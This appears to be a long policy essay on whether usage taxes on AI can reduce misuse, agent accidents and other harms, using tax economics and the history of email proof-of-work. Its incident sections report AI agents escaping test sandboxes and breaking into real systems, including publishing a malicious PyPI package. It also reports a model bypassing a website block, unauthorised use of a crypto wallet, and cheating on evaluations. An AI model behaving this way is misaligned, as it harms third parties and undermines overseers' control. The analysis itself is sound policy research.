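The assumption that demand falls in a straight line all the way to the ideal tax is a more serious problem for catastrophic misuse. In the trillion-query example, the ideal tax on a dangerous query is $1 million, but demand would reach zero at a tax of 4 cents if everyone responded equally. Nobody can make fewer than zero queries, so raising the tax from 4 cents to $1 million would not reduce use any further.

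R² can greatly understate the value of a crude filter. Suppose a classifier flags 1 million of the trillion queries, including all 10,000 dangerous ones. Only 1% of the flagged queries are dangerous, and R² is about 0.01. The government then charges $10,000 for each flagged query, the group's average expected harm. Nearly every flagged user would give up, which would avoid almost all of the $10 billion in harm. If each of the 990,000 harmless flagged queries had been worth as much as $1,000 to its user, the loss would be just under $1 billion. The filter would therefore capture roughly 90% of the possible gain.

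R² is a sensible guide for gasoline and refrigerators, where harms are roughly as large as prices. For misuse, where one query might do tens of millions of times more harm than it costs, it is more informative to count the harmless users a policy burdens and the dangerous ones it stops. A classifier can be wrong about 99% of the queries it flags and still do far more good than a uniform tax.

### Fleischer's case against taxing uneven harms

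The legal scholar Victor Fleischer thinks academics recommend corrective taxes far too readily. In *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* (2015), he argues that such a tax is easy to design only if everyone causes the same harm with each additional unit. A government then needs one rate and a way to count units, which is about as much as most tax offices can handle. Carbon dioxide fits this description, but Fleischer worries that people overlook how unusual it is because so many discussions of corrective taxes start with carbon.

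*Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* names two situations in which a corrective tax is likely to be the best instrument. In the first, the harm varies little with its source, as with global pollution. In the second, the harm varies but officials can easily observe and sort the differences, as with a congestion charge that is higher at rush hour. Fleischer expects many food taxes to do little for public health and contends that most taxes on vices raise money without changing behavior.

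Deliberate misuse of AI clearly fails the first test and mostly fails the second, at least when the tax office only counts tokens. Fleischer's argument therefore strongly supports the view that a volume-based tax is unlikely to be the best instrument against catastrophic misuse.

Diamond's formula shows that a uniform tax can still improve on no tax, and by a lot if the most harmful users respond to it. California's drivers did respond, and those with the dirtiest cars responded most. Knittel and Sandler calculate that this made the health benefits of each gallon saved about 90% larger than if drivers of clean and dirty cars had responded equally. A tax that falls far short of the ideal can therefore still be worth having, and Fleischer's criticism isn't enough to rule one out without evidence about how users respond.

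Guns may be a closer comparison with AI than carbon is. Most gun owners never shoot anyone, but a few kill people, and the tax office can't tell at the time of sale which buyers will. Brunson (2019) reports in *Paying for Gun Violence* that Fleischer considers guns one of the least promising uses of a corrective tax for this reason. Brunson accepts the point and instead proposes a gun tax to compensate society for the medical bills, property damage and police work that gun violence causes. Estimates of the annual cost in the United States run from $45.6 billion to $229 billion. In Brunson's view, the tax would succeed if it covered those costs, even if it prevented no shootings.

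Someone could defend an AI usage tax in the same way. In the trillion-query example, a 1-cent tax raises $7.5 billion a year. This equals the expected harm that remains if misusers respond like everyone else, but falls short of the $9.75 billion that remains if they respond a tenth as much. Harmless users would pay nearly all of the tax, so it would be more like compulsory insurance than a charge on wrongdoers. The annual costs of gun violence are fairly steady, whereas there might be no AI catastrophe for decades and then one that costs much more than the fund holds.

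### Uniform proxy rates for AI

Faivre and Cen are more sympathetic to imperfect taxes. They acknowledge that the cost of AI's harms is often unknown and varies by context. They suggest that a uniform rate on a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the harm) may then be a second-best approximation. Their example is a social cost that varies by location.

Evidence from other markets suggests that this defense can work when harm differs by location. Identical refrigerators cause different amounts of carbon dioxide in different parts of the United States, because some regions burn dirtier fuel to generate the extra electricity. Jacobsen and colleagues found that ignoring these differences makes a policy only slightly less effective. A uniform rate on the electricity that data centers use might be tolerable for a similar reason, though the effects of that electricity use on local water supplies and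 household bills could vary much more.

The harm from misuse varies far more between AI queries. In the trillion-query example, the ideal tax is zero for nearly every query and $1 million for the rest, so a 1-cent tax is too high for useful queries and too low for dangerous ones. Raising or lowering the rate would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

Their own criteria for taxing usage also suggest that such a tax suits rare misuse poorly. They consider a tax close to the customer most natural when harm grows with use, demand responds to price, and people can switch to less harmful alternatives. When the harm is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted release of a powerful model without safeguards, they think it important to price that activity itself, further up the supply chain. They also describe the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe as inherently speculative.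 That uncertainty matters for a corrective tax because doubling the estimated harm doubles the best rate.

Faivre and Cen point out that a government unsure of the right rate can set it low, which limits the damage to useful activity and still raises money. The trillion-query example supports this advice. With linear demand, any tax below twice the best rate produces a net gain, and a tax at half the best rate achieves three quarters of the possible gain. If misusers respond a tenth as much as other users, the best rate is 0.1 cents, so a tax of 0.05 cents gains about $9.4 million and one of 0.3 cents does net harm. H.R. 10044's starting rate of 3% of revenue would come to 0.06 cents on a 2-cent query, well below the 0.2 cents above which the tax does net harm.

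At such rates, however, the cost of collecting the tax matters. A tax of 0.1 cents per query would raise $975 million a year but produce a net gain of only $12.5 million. If the government and the AI companies together spent more than about 1.3% of the revenue on counting queries, filing returns and settling disputes, the gain from reduced misuse would disappear.

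## Whether people who misuse AI respond to its price

Whether a uniform tax helps depends mostly on how much dangerous users cut back when AI gets more expensive. The objection's third premise is that they barely cut back. AI is only one of the expenses of an attack, so how much they cut back depends heavily on how large that expense is.

### A $168 break-in

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

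A 2% tax would add $3.36 to that bill and a 10% tax would add $16.80. The cheapest run cost $50, so ordinary variation between runs changes the bill far more than either tax would. The median cost of the same job with the older GPT-6 Astra was $429. A tax on the newer model would have to be about 155% to bring the cost back up to that level.

If the break-in is worth $100,000 to the attacker, a tax would have to be $99,832, or about 594 times the untaxed cost, to remove the profit. One group in Anthropic's misuse report sought much more, between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, for about 26 gigabytes of data it stole from a single victim. Another attacker claimed to have collected smaller sums, bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 (rewards that companies pay people who report security flaws), from two companies it had broken into and extorted. Even $2,000 is about twelve times the cost of the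 median run.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute intended. The models still had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

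A real break-in might therefore cost much more. If it cost 100 times as much, the AI bill would be $16,800 and a 10% tax would add $1,680. The tax would still have to be about 495% to eliminate the profit from a $100,000 gain, far above any rate in the current proposals.

### The other costs of an attack

Attackers buy AI for what it helps them do, so a tax prevents harm only to the extent that it makes the whole attack less attractive. Economists call this derived demand. For a small tax that the provider passes on in full, the effect is roughly

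percentage fall in attacks = s × η × percentage rise in the price of AI

Here s is AI's share of the total cost of an attack, and η is the percentage fall in attacks for each 1% rise in that cost.

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in total, including servers, helpers, money laundering and the attacker's own time. If $168 of that goes to AI, AI makes up 1.7% of the total. A 10% tax on AI then raises the cost of the attack by 0.17%. Even if attackers are quite sensitive to total cost, with an η of 2, the tax prevents only about one attack in 300.

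Attackers' AI use might fall by more than that, because they could do some of the work themselves or choose a cheaper model, but the attack would still happen.

The share s is likely to grow as AI takes over more of the work. If a model does nearly everything, a 10% tax raises the cost of the attack by nearly 10%. The attack is then so cheap that most targets are still worth attacking after the tax, but some marginal ones are not. For example, an attacker who expects to earn $180 on average from a target will go ahead if the attack costs $168, but will give up if the tax raises the cost to $184.80. Anthropic writes that autonomous AI has lowered attackers' costs without much changing what they can gain, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". A tax would reverse a little of this change, depending on how many targets were close to the margin.

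People who want to cause a catastrophe are unlikely to make this calculation. Someone who hopes to black out a region has usually chosen the target for reasons other than money, and $16.80 doesn't change those reasons. For a government weapons program, the tax is negligible relative to its budget.

A high price could still stop a person who can't pay it. A teenager with $200 can afford the median run now but couldn't at $10,000. But raising the price that far would take a tax of about 5,850%, and a small charity whose legitimate work costs $168 before the tax would also face a $10,000 bill.

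### How quickly falling prices cancel a tax

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that falling prices soon offset a modest tax. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. It falls fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches the score, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

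If prices fall by a factor of k each year, a tax at rate r raises the price above its starting level for only

ln(1 + r) ÷ ln(k) years

For a 10% tax and a 13-fold fall, that is 0.095 ÷ 2.565, or about two weeks.

Other ways of measuring prices show a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half (a factor of 2.1).

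| Tax on AI | Prices fall 13-fold a year | Prices fall 4.7-fold a year | Prices fall 2.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 594 times the untaxed cost | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 8.8 years |

Zhu's figure is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that models may have seen during training changed it by 0.49 log points a year. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

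The right measure depends on what an attacker needs. Epoch's approach better fits an attacker who needs a fixed level of skill and can wait for the cheapest model that has it. One who always wants the strongest model may save nothing from one year to the next. Neither measure is based on the price of actual attacks, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

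However cheap AI becomes, a 10% tax still makes it cost 10% more than it would without the tax. But when prices are falling, the tax can't hold the cost of an attack at any particular level for long. If the $168 break-in became 13 times cheaper in a year, it would cost about $13, and the 10% tax would add $1.29. The attacker's possible gain would presumably be as large as before.

A fixed tax per token would lose less of its effect as tokens get cheaper, because it would become a larger percentage of their price. But that percentage would rise just as fast for everyone else, and an attacker could still save money by using a newer model that needed fewer tokens for the same job.

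### Who pays when the access is stolen

Companies that use AI through an API identify themselves with a key, a secret code that shows the provider which customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, repeatedly used AI through stolen keys. Anthropic reports that one of them used a victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. If the attacker ran up $5,000 of usage in that time, a 10% tax would have added $500 to the victim's bill and cost the attacker nothing.

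The French-speaking activist who built a search engine for political opponents also ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys. The activist's software found exposed keys, checked that they worked and rotated among them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Another group's system automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it obtained them.

Theft of this kind doesn't prove that attackers care about the price of AI. Anthropic says a stolen key can also be resold, and that it disguises the attacker's activity as the owner's. That disguise would be useful even if AI were free.

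The trade in cheap access is better evidence that price matters to some people who misuse AI. Brokers sell stolen keys to attackers and to fraudulent resellers, who offer discounted access until the keys stop working. (One service that claimed to sell discounted access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.) Some buyers are probably ordinary people looking for a bargain, but the attackers among them do seem to respond to price by finding a cheaper supply and going ahead with the attack.

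A tax would make stolen keys slightly more attractive. If buyers will pay up to half the official price for a stolen key, a 10% tax on legitimate use would let thieves charge up to 10% more. Part of the extra cost meant to discourage misusers would then go to the thieves.

### Free accounts and flat subscriptions

Many people pay nothing for AI, and many others pay a fixed monthly fee. The percentage markup at the point of sale that Irwin and colleagues propose would add nothing to a free message. H.R. 10044's fair-market-value calculation might cover free usage, but the company would owe the tax, and users would notice only if their free allowance shrank.

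A 10% tax on a $20 monthly subscription adds $2 a month whether the subscriber sends five messages or five thousand. The next message still costs nothing until the subscriber reaches a usage limit. The tax might persuade a few people to cancel, but it gives the remaining subscribers no reason to send fewer messages.

Usage limits can constrain people whom prices don't, but determined users get around them. Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh ran an automated fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, rotating among them to avoid the limits and escape detection. If providers responded to a tax by shrinking free allowances, someone like this would need more accounts, while a student with one account would get less help.

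### The attempt to price spam out of email

Some abuse does depend on the cost of each unit. A spammer sends millions of emails because each costs almost nothing, so even a tiny charge should hurt. In the 1990s and 2000s, this reasoning led to proposals for a charge on every email. The best-known version, proof of work, used computing time instead of money. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor first suggested it in 1992. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the recipient accepts the message. The puzzle is slow to solve but quick to check, and a person who sends only a few emails hardly notices it.

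Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost no more than $1 a day for hardware, electricity and internet. At 0.005 cents per email, about the lowest price at which spam was then profitable, the spammer had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per email would limit the computer to about that number.

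But spammers could charge their advertisers more if all spam became more expensive. They had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. About one spam email in 33,000 led to a sale, so at that rate the advertising for each sale would cost $33. A mortgage lead was worth $50 and a mobile phone sale about $85, so some advertisers could easily have paid this. To make spam unprofitable at 0.1 cents per email, the puzzle had to limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds.

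Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who used other people's computers. Viruses had already infected perhaps a million machines, and a spammer who controlled them could solve puzzles without paying for the computing and without the owners noticing. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email meant limiting each hijacked machine to 250 emails a day, which required a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve.

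Ordinary users would have had to solve the same puzzles. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which seems comfortably below either limit. The trouble was that people vary. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

| | Limit based on spammers' profits | Limit based on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
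| Emails allowed per spamming machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time to solve each puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Legitimate senders over the limit, counting by the day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders over the limit, counting by the hour | 5% | 13% |

The first column accounts for spammers' ability to buy computers up to four times as fast as other people's. The hourly figures are worse because many people turned on a computer, sent all their email and turned it off, while a spammer's machine solved puzzles day and night.

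Charging real money would have been simpler but expensive. Laurie and Clayton's presentation of the paper put the cost of a one-cent charge at $91 billion a year, which matches one cent on each of the 25 billion legitimate emails people then sent each day. At the response rates above, a cent per email would have added about $333 to the cost of each sale, enough to stop a great deal of spam. But owners of hijacked computers might have received enormous bills.

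Spam made up about 65% of all email at the time, so the same charge on every email would have fallen mostly on spam. It still looked like a bad idea, because spammers could avoid paying and busy legitimate senders resembled small spammers. A tax on AI usage meant to prevent catastrophes has both problems, and it would fall mostly on legitimate use.

Supporters of email charges replied that a scheme need not charge everyone equally. Adam Back, who invented the proof-of-work system Hashcash, pointed out that it could charge only for the first message between two people. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, agreed that this might change the calculations but said it would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed using spam filters to decide which messages to charge for.

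Debin Liu and L. Jean Camp argued in a 2006 paper that proof of work could succeed if it required different amounts of work from different senders. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* objected that there were still too many hijacked computers. All of these schemes abandon the uniform charge, and the last two depend on a prior judgment about who is likely to be sending spam.

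### Fraud with thin margins

Some AI-assisted fraud has the same economics as spam. Suppose a scammer has a model write and send 100,000 messages at 1 cent each, for a total of $1,000, and one recipient in 10,000 falls for it. If each of the ten victims loses $105, the scammer makes $50. A 10% tax costs the scammer another $100 and turns that profit into a $50 loss. If each victim loses $500, the same tax only cuts the profit from $4,000 to $3,900, and the scam continues.

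A usage tax would therefore discourage the least profitable scams first. That could help, since people lose money to small scams too, but these scams also take the least from each victim relative to the AI they use. Scammers might also write shorter messages, move to a cheaper model or target people more likely to pay. Better targeting could leave the number of victims nearly unchanged while AI use fell sharply.

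Anthropic's case studies show attackers looking for cheap or free access, but estimating their price elasticity would require data on how much AI the same kinds of people used at different prices. An AI company could try to estimate it from its own records. It could measure how usage changed after a price cut among accounts it later banned for fraud, and compare that with the change among similar accounts it never banned. The result would apply only to the misusers it had caught, and probably only to common kinds of fraud. People planning catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their elasticity this way.

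### Switching to models nobody taxes

Even a misuser who cares about price can avoid a tax by switching to a model it doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models (those anyone can download and run) that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the strongest models on several general benchmarks. Someone who runs one at home pays for hardware and electricity but buys no tokens that the government could tax. Mark Cuban's proposal exempts such use.

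Those benchmarks don't test long, autonomous attacks, where models that run on home computers may be further behind. But if the same lag applied to hacking, somebody could run a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities at home by about the end of 2027.

The cheapest untaxed alternative also limits how much a tax can add to the cost of an attack. Suppose an attacker can do the $168 job with an open model on a rented machine for $200, including the extra trouble. A 10% tax leaves the commercial model cheaper. Above 19%, the attacker switches and pays $200 however high the tax goes, and so would never pay the tax at the rate of 594 times the untaxed cost.

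If attackers switch to an open model to avoid the tax, their attacks could be less dangerous if that model is much weaker. But the provider can no longer screen their queries with classifiers or investigate them, so a tax high enough to influence attackers could make some of them harder to catch.

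## When usage volume does track risk

Even if a volume-based tax deters no attackers, its supporters can argue that volume is a fair measure of risk. A company that answers more queries probably answers a larger number of dangerous ones. It also runs more agents that could do damage by accident, and it uses more electricity. The revenue from the tax could pay for protection against misuse.

### Providers with different safeguards

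The number of times a year that a provider's models help with serious misuse is roughly

expected incidents = volume × attempt rate × safeguard failure rate

Volume is the number of queries. The attempt rate is the share of queries in which someone seeks dangerous help, and the safeguard failure rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. If both rates were the same at every provider, incidents would be proportional to volume. A tax on volume would then charge each provider for its share of the risk, even though nobody could tell which queries were dangerous.

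But suppose failure rates differ. In this hypothetical example, one query in 100 million is an attempt at both providers:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| Attempts at misuse | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Safeguard failure rate | 1% | 50% |
| Successful misuses | 100 | 500 |
| Tax at 0.1 cents per query | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Tax per successful misuse | $10 million | $200,000 |

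Provider B has five times as many incidents as Provider A and pays a tenth as much tax. If B also charges half as much per query, a percentage tax would collect a twentieth as much from B as from A.

Usage volume tracks risk better when providers differ enormously in size. A startup with 100 million queries a year and no safeguards would have one successful misuse, compared with A's 100. If attempt rates are equal, the larger of two providers has more incidents unless its safeguards' failure rate is lower by a bigger factor than its volume is higher. A has 10,000 times the startup's volume and a failure rate 100 times lower, so ranking by volume puts the two in the right order. It ranks A and B incorrectly because A has only ten times B's volume but a failure rate 50 times lower.

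Better safeguards make volume a worse guide to risk. If A reduced its failure rate to 0.01%, it would have one successful misuse a year, the same as the startup, but would still owe 10,000 times as much tax.

Attempt rates are unlikely to be equal either, because people who want dangerous help have a reason to look for the provider least likely to refuse. If half of these people moved from A to B, A would have 50 successful misuses and B would have 3,000. The total would rise from 600 to 3,050, while the tax on each provider would hardly change. The avian influenza researcher did something similar within a single company, using weaker Claude models because of the classifiers on stronger ones.

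Weaker models may also do less damage per misuse, which strengthens the case for a volume tax. If a successful misuse at B were only a tenth as harmful as one at A, B's original 500 would do as much harm as 50 at A, and A would again cause more harm overall. A provider's risk therefore depends on what its models can do, who uses them and how well its safeguards work, as well as on volume, and a tax on volume gives the provider no reason to improve those safeguards.

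### Accidents by AI agents

AI can cause harm without a dangerous customer. An agent can break into a computer or spend a stranger's money while doing a job its owner thought was harmless. If every run has the same small chance of going wrong, ten times as many runs should produce about ten times as many accidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data sets. This led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. The rate could be higher among runs that actually had internet access,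 since the 141,006 include every run in which access was possible.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In another run, a different Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

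Even a low accident rate produces many accidents when companies run enough agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. The cases include failed attempts to get around restrictions, and most are not known to have caused real harm. Companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and in one set of experiments Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would include 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic had designed those experiments so that the model couldn't finish the task without escaping, which isn't true of most everyday jobs.

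The risk of accidents may also depend on how long an agent works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Suppose an agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident in each hour of work. A 30-hour job then has a 0.03% chance of an accident, 180 times the chance in a ten-minute job, and would use roughly 180 times as many tokens. A tax per token makes sense for this kind of risk, and it works much better than a tax per customer request, which would charge both jobs the same.

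### Which tasks lead to accidents

Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts suggests that serious accidents are spread very unevenly. The first 141,006 transcripts, 0.03% of the total, contained six runs with break-ins, and the wider search found only one more. If break-ins had been as common throughout the whole set, there would have been about 20,500.

Anthropic selected the first group for possible internet access before it knew about any break-ins, so hindsight doesn't explain this difference. The difference exists partly because an agent without a connection can't attack an outside company. Someone could still check for that difference in risk before a run began, and a token count doesn't include it.

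All seven runs took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Four of the seven attacked the same company because the exercise's made-up target happened to share its name with a real website.

OpenAI says Irregular notified it on July 29 that a configuration mistake had also let its models reach the public internet during capture-the-flag tests. In one test, which may have been the same exercise, the fictional target again had the name of a real domain. Because two companies' models had the same kind of accident in the same partner's tests, the setup is a more likely cause than the amount of use.

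Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons to expect trouble in hacking exercises. The exercises favor models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to make sure that every exercise has a solution.

The same number of runs can also be much more dangerous with one model than with another. When Anthropic recreated features of these incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

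Some accidents happen outside hacking exercises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that got past a government website's block during a research task and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In a separate test, another model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October 2026, mostly from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose most of these until months later. Known accidents are therefore probably an undercount, and the milder ones may be spread more widely than the break-ins.

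The published cases also come mostly from settings where people were looking for misbehavior. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 from its own tests of AI capabilities. METR found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated, then chose the ones it found most interesting in a quick review. Anthropic considers the behavior in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But accidents are also easiest to miss in ordinary use, because an office worker whose agent misbehaves may never read the transcript.

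### What a charge per run would do about accidents

One of the main weaknesses of a usage tax is that people who intend harm may hide from it or pay any price. This is less serious for accidents, because a company that runs agents usually pays its own bill and doesn't want an accident, so it has no reason to do either. If one run in a million caused $100,000 of harm to other people, and all runs were equally risky, a charge of 10 cents per run would equal the expected harm.

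Now suppose that 1% of runs cause 99% of the harm. The expected harm is $9.90 for each risky run and 0.1 cents for each of the others. A 10-cent charge would be about 100 times too low for the risky runs and 100 times too high for the rest.

The tax would also fail to reward the cheapest precautions. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which would not have required fewer runs. The company also found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A tester who cut off internet access or turned on the classifiers would owe the same tax as one who did neither.

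Safety work uses a lot of tokens. If the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude read in the wider search averaged 20,000 tokens, that review used 184 billion tokens, and a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have added $92,000 to its cost. A company that uses one model to monitor another could pay more tax than a company that runs its agents without monitoring.

Many usage taxes would miss these accidents, because they happened while companies were training or testing their own models. Irwin and colleagues would tax sales to final consumers, which don't include a company's own use of its models. H.R. 10044's calculation of fair market value might cover some internal use.

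### Electricity and emotional dependence

Electricity use tracks volume more directly, since every answer takes some computing. That use can raise costs for other people. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio, an electric utility, told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. A tax on tokens would raise the price of the activity that uses the power.

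But a large model can use far more electricity per token than a small one, and a fixed tax per token charges both the same. A company that halves its electricity use per token saves nothing on the tax, although it has halved the harm. A tax on electricity avoids both problems. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

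Some of the costs don't depend on how much electricity data centers use, because utilities have to build for the demand they expect. If a data center uses less than planned, the utility may be able to recover the cost from other customers, so low usage can raise household bills. Ohio regulators responded by requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. Under that rule, a center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays for 85. A token tax would charge it less for using less, even though the unused capacity creates the cost for its neighbors.

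Emotional dependence on chatbots may also grow with use, though it matters a great deal whose use grows. Suppose 990 of a service's 1,000 users send 20 messages a day each, the other ten send 500 each, and only those ten are dependent. They are 1% of users but send about 20% of the messages, so they would pay about 20% of a tax per message. The tax would match risk far better here than it does for weapons, and more as it does for alcohol.

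A per-token tax would track risk even less well. At 500 tokens per message, each of the ten would use 250,000 tokens a day and owe about 12 cents at a rate of 50 cents per million. A programmer's agent can use that many tokens on a single request. The tax would fall more heavily on software companies than on a service designed to keep lonely people talking.

People who depend on a chatbot might also be slow to cut back in response to a tax, as heavy drinkers are, especially if they pay a flat monthly fee. Much of the harm falls on the users themselves, which the usual corrective tax doesn't address. A government could still discourage heavy use for people's own good, but it would need evidence that long conversations cause the harm, since people who are already unhappy may talk to chatbots more.

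### Paying for oversight

The tax revenue could reduce misuse by paying for oversight, as Faivre and Cen propose. They note that many auditing and testing tools are still at an early stage, and that governments struggle to compete with private companies for people who could build them. American fuel taxes, one of their examples of a revenue-raising tax, pay for highways, which are useful even if the tax doesn't persuade anyone to drive less.

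Providers A and B show how different the two effects can be in size. Together they sell 1.1 trillion queries a year. If each query costs 2 cents, a 1% tax raises about $219 million. With an elasticity of 0.5, usage falls by 0.5%. If misusers respond like everyone else, a generous assumption, successful misuses fall from 600 to 597.

Spending the $219 million on oversight would prevent just as many if it cut B's safeguard failure rate from 50% to 49.7%, and 100 if it cut the rate to 40%. Nobody can be sure how much the spending would achieve, but unless the money were spent very badly, it would do at least as much good as the tax's effect on price.

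That benefit comes from the spending, however, and $219 million from income tax would pay for the same auditors, so it isn't evidence that taxing tokens deters misuse. Someone who defends the tax as a source of money should compare it with other sources on how much it costs to collect and how much useful activity it discourages. By that standard, it doesn't matter that A pays ten times as much as B, because the government can collect most of the money from A and spend most of its effort on B.

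Faivre and Cen see practical reasons to prefer a tax. Companies already file tax returns and governments already audit them, so an AI tax could begin sooner than a new system of oversight. Congress can also pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can often hold up other bills that lack a larger majority. A modest tax might therefore become law while stricter AI rules were stalled.

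Tax revenue might not keep up with the risk, though. A percentage tax brings in less money when prices fall faster than usage grows, but lower prices don't make a model safer. A fixed charge per token avoids that problem but would bring in less as models needed fewer tokens for the same work.

Reserving the revenue for oversight would help, but it would make the money somewhat harder to redirect if needs changed, and it wouldn't guarantee that oversight grew. If Congress gave an agency $219 million from the tax but cut $150 million from its other funding, the agency would have only $69 million more to spend.

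## Taxes, liability and access rules aimed at dangerous uses

A provider that knows a query will help someone build a biological weapon should refuse to answer it. Charging for the answer would protect people only if the charge were too high for anyone to pay, and refusing achieves the same thing more simply. If the provider knows a query is harmless, there is no harm to charge for. A tax aimed at dangerous use therefore has a role only where nobody can be sure whether a query is dangerous. The size of that role depends on how much a classifier or an identity check can reveal.

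### What a flag reveals when danger is rare

Suppose people send 10 billion queries, of which one in 10 million is dangerous. A classifier flags 90% of the dangerous queries and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | About 10 million |
| Not flagged | 100 | About 9.99 billion |

A flagged query is 900 times as likely to be dangerous as an average query. But for each dangerous query among the flags there are still about 11,000 harmless ones. The general rule is

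odds of danger after a flag = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The ratio on the right (the likelihood ratio) is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. Multiplying odds of 1 to 10 million by 900 gives odds of about 1 to 11,000.

Perfect detection would hardly change those odds, since there would still be 10,000 harmless flags for each dangerous one. Cutting false alarms to a tenth, with detection unchanged, would reduce that number to about 1,100. The detection rate still matters because it determines how many dangerous queries go unflagged.

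### A surcharge on flagged queries

If each dangerous query carries $1 million of expected harm, the expected harm averages 10 cents across all queries and $90 across flagged queries. A corrective surcharge on flagged queries would therefore be $90 each. If everyone paid it, it would raise about $900 million, including $81,000 from dangerous queries. Harmless users would pay more than 99.9% of the tax, even though it applies only to flagged queries.

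Most of those users would give up instead of paying. Suppose only 5% of the harmless flagged queries are worth $90 to the person asking, but 80% of the dangerous ones are, because attackers have more at stake. That leaves 500,000 harmless queries and 720 dangerous ones, and the average expected harm per query rises to about $1,440, or 16 times the surcharge. Raising the surcharge to $1,440 would probably drive away more researchers than attackers, and the average would rise again. Insurers have a similar problem, called adverse selection, when higher premiums drive away their safest customers.

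Refusing every flagged query works better in this example. It removes $900 million of expected harm and is worthwhile if the 10 million lost answers are worth less than $90 each on average. Answers to homework questions about viruses are surely worth less than that, but an answer that a company's drug project depends on may be worth more.

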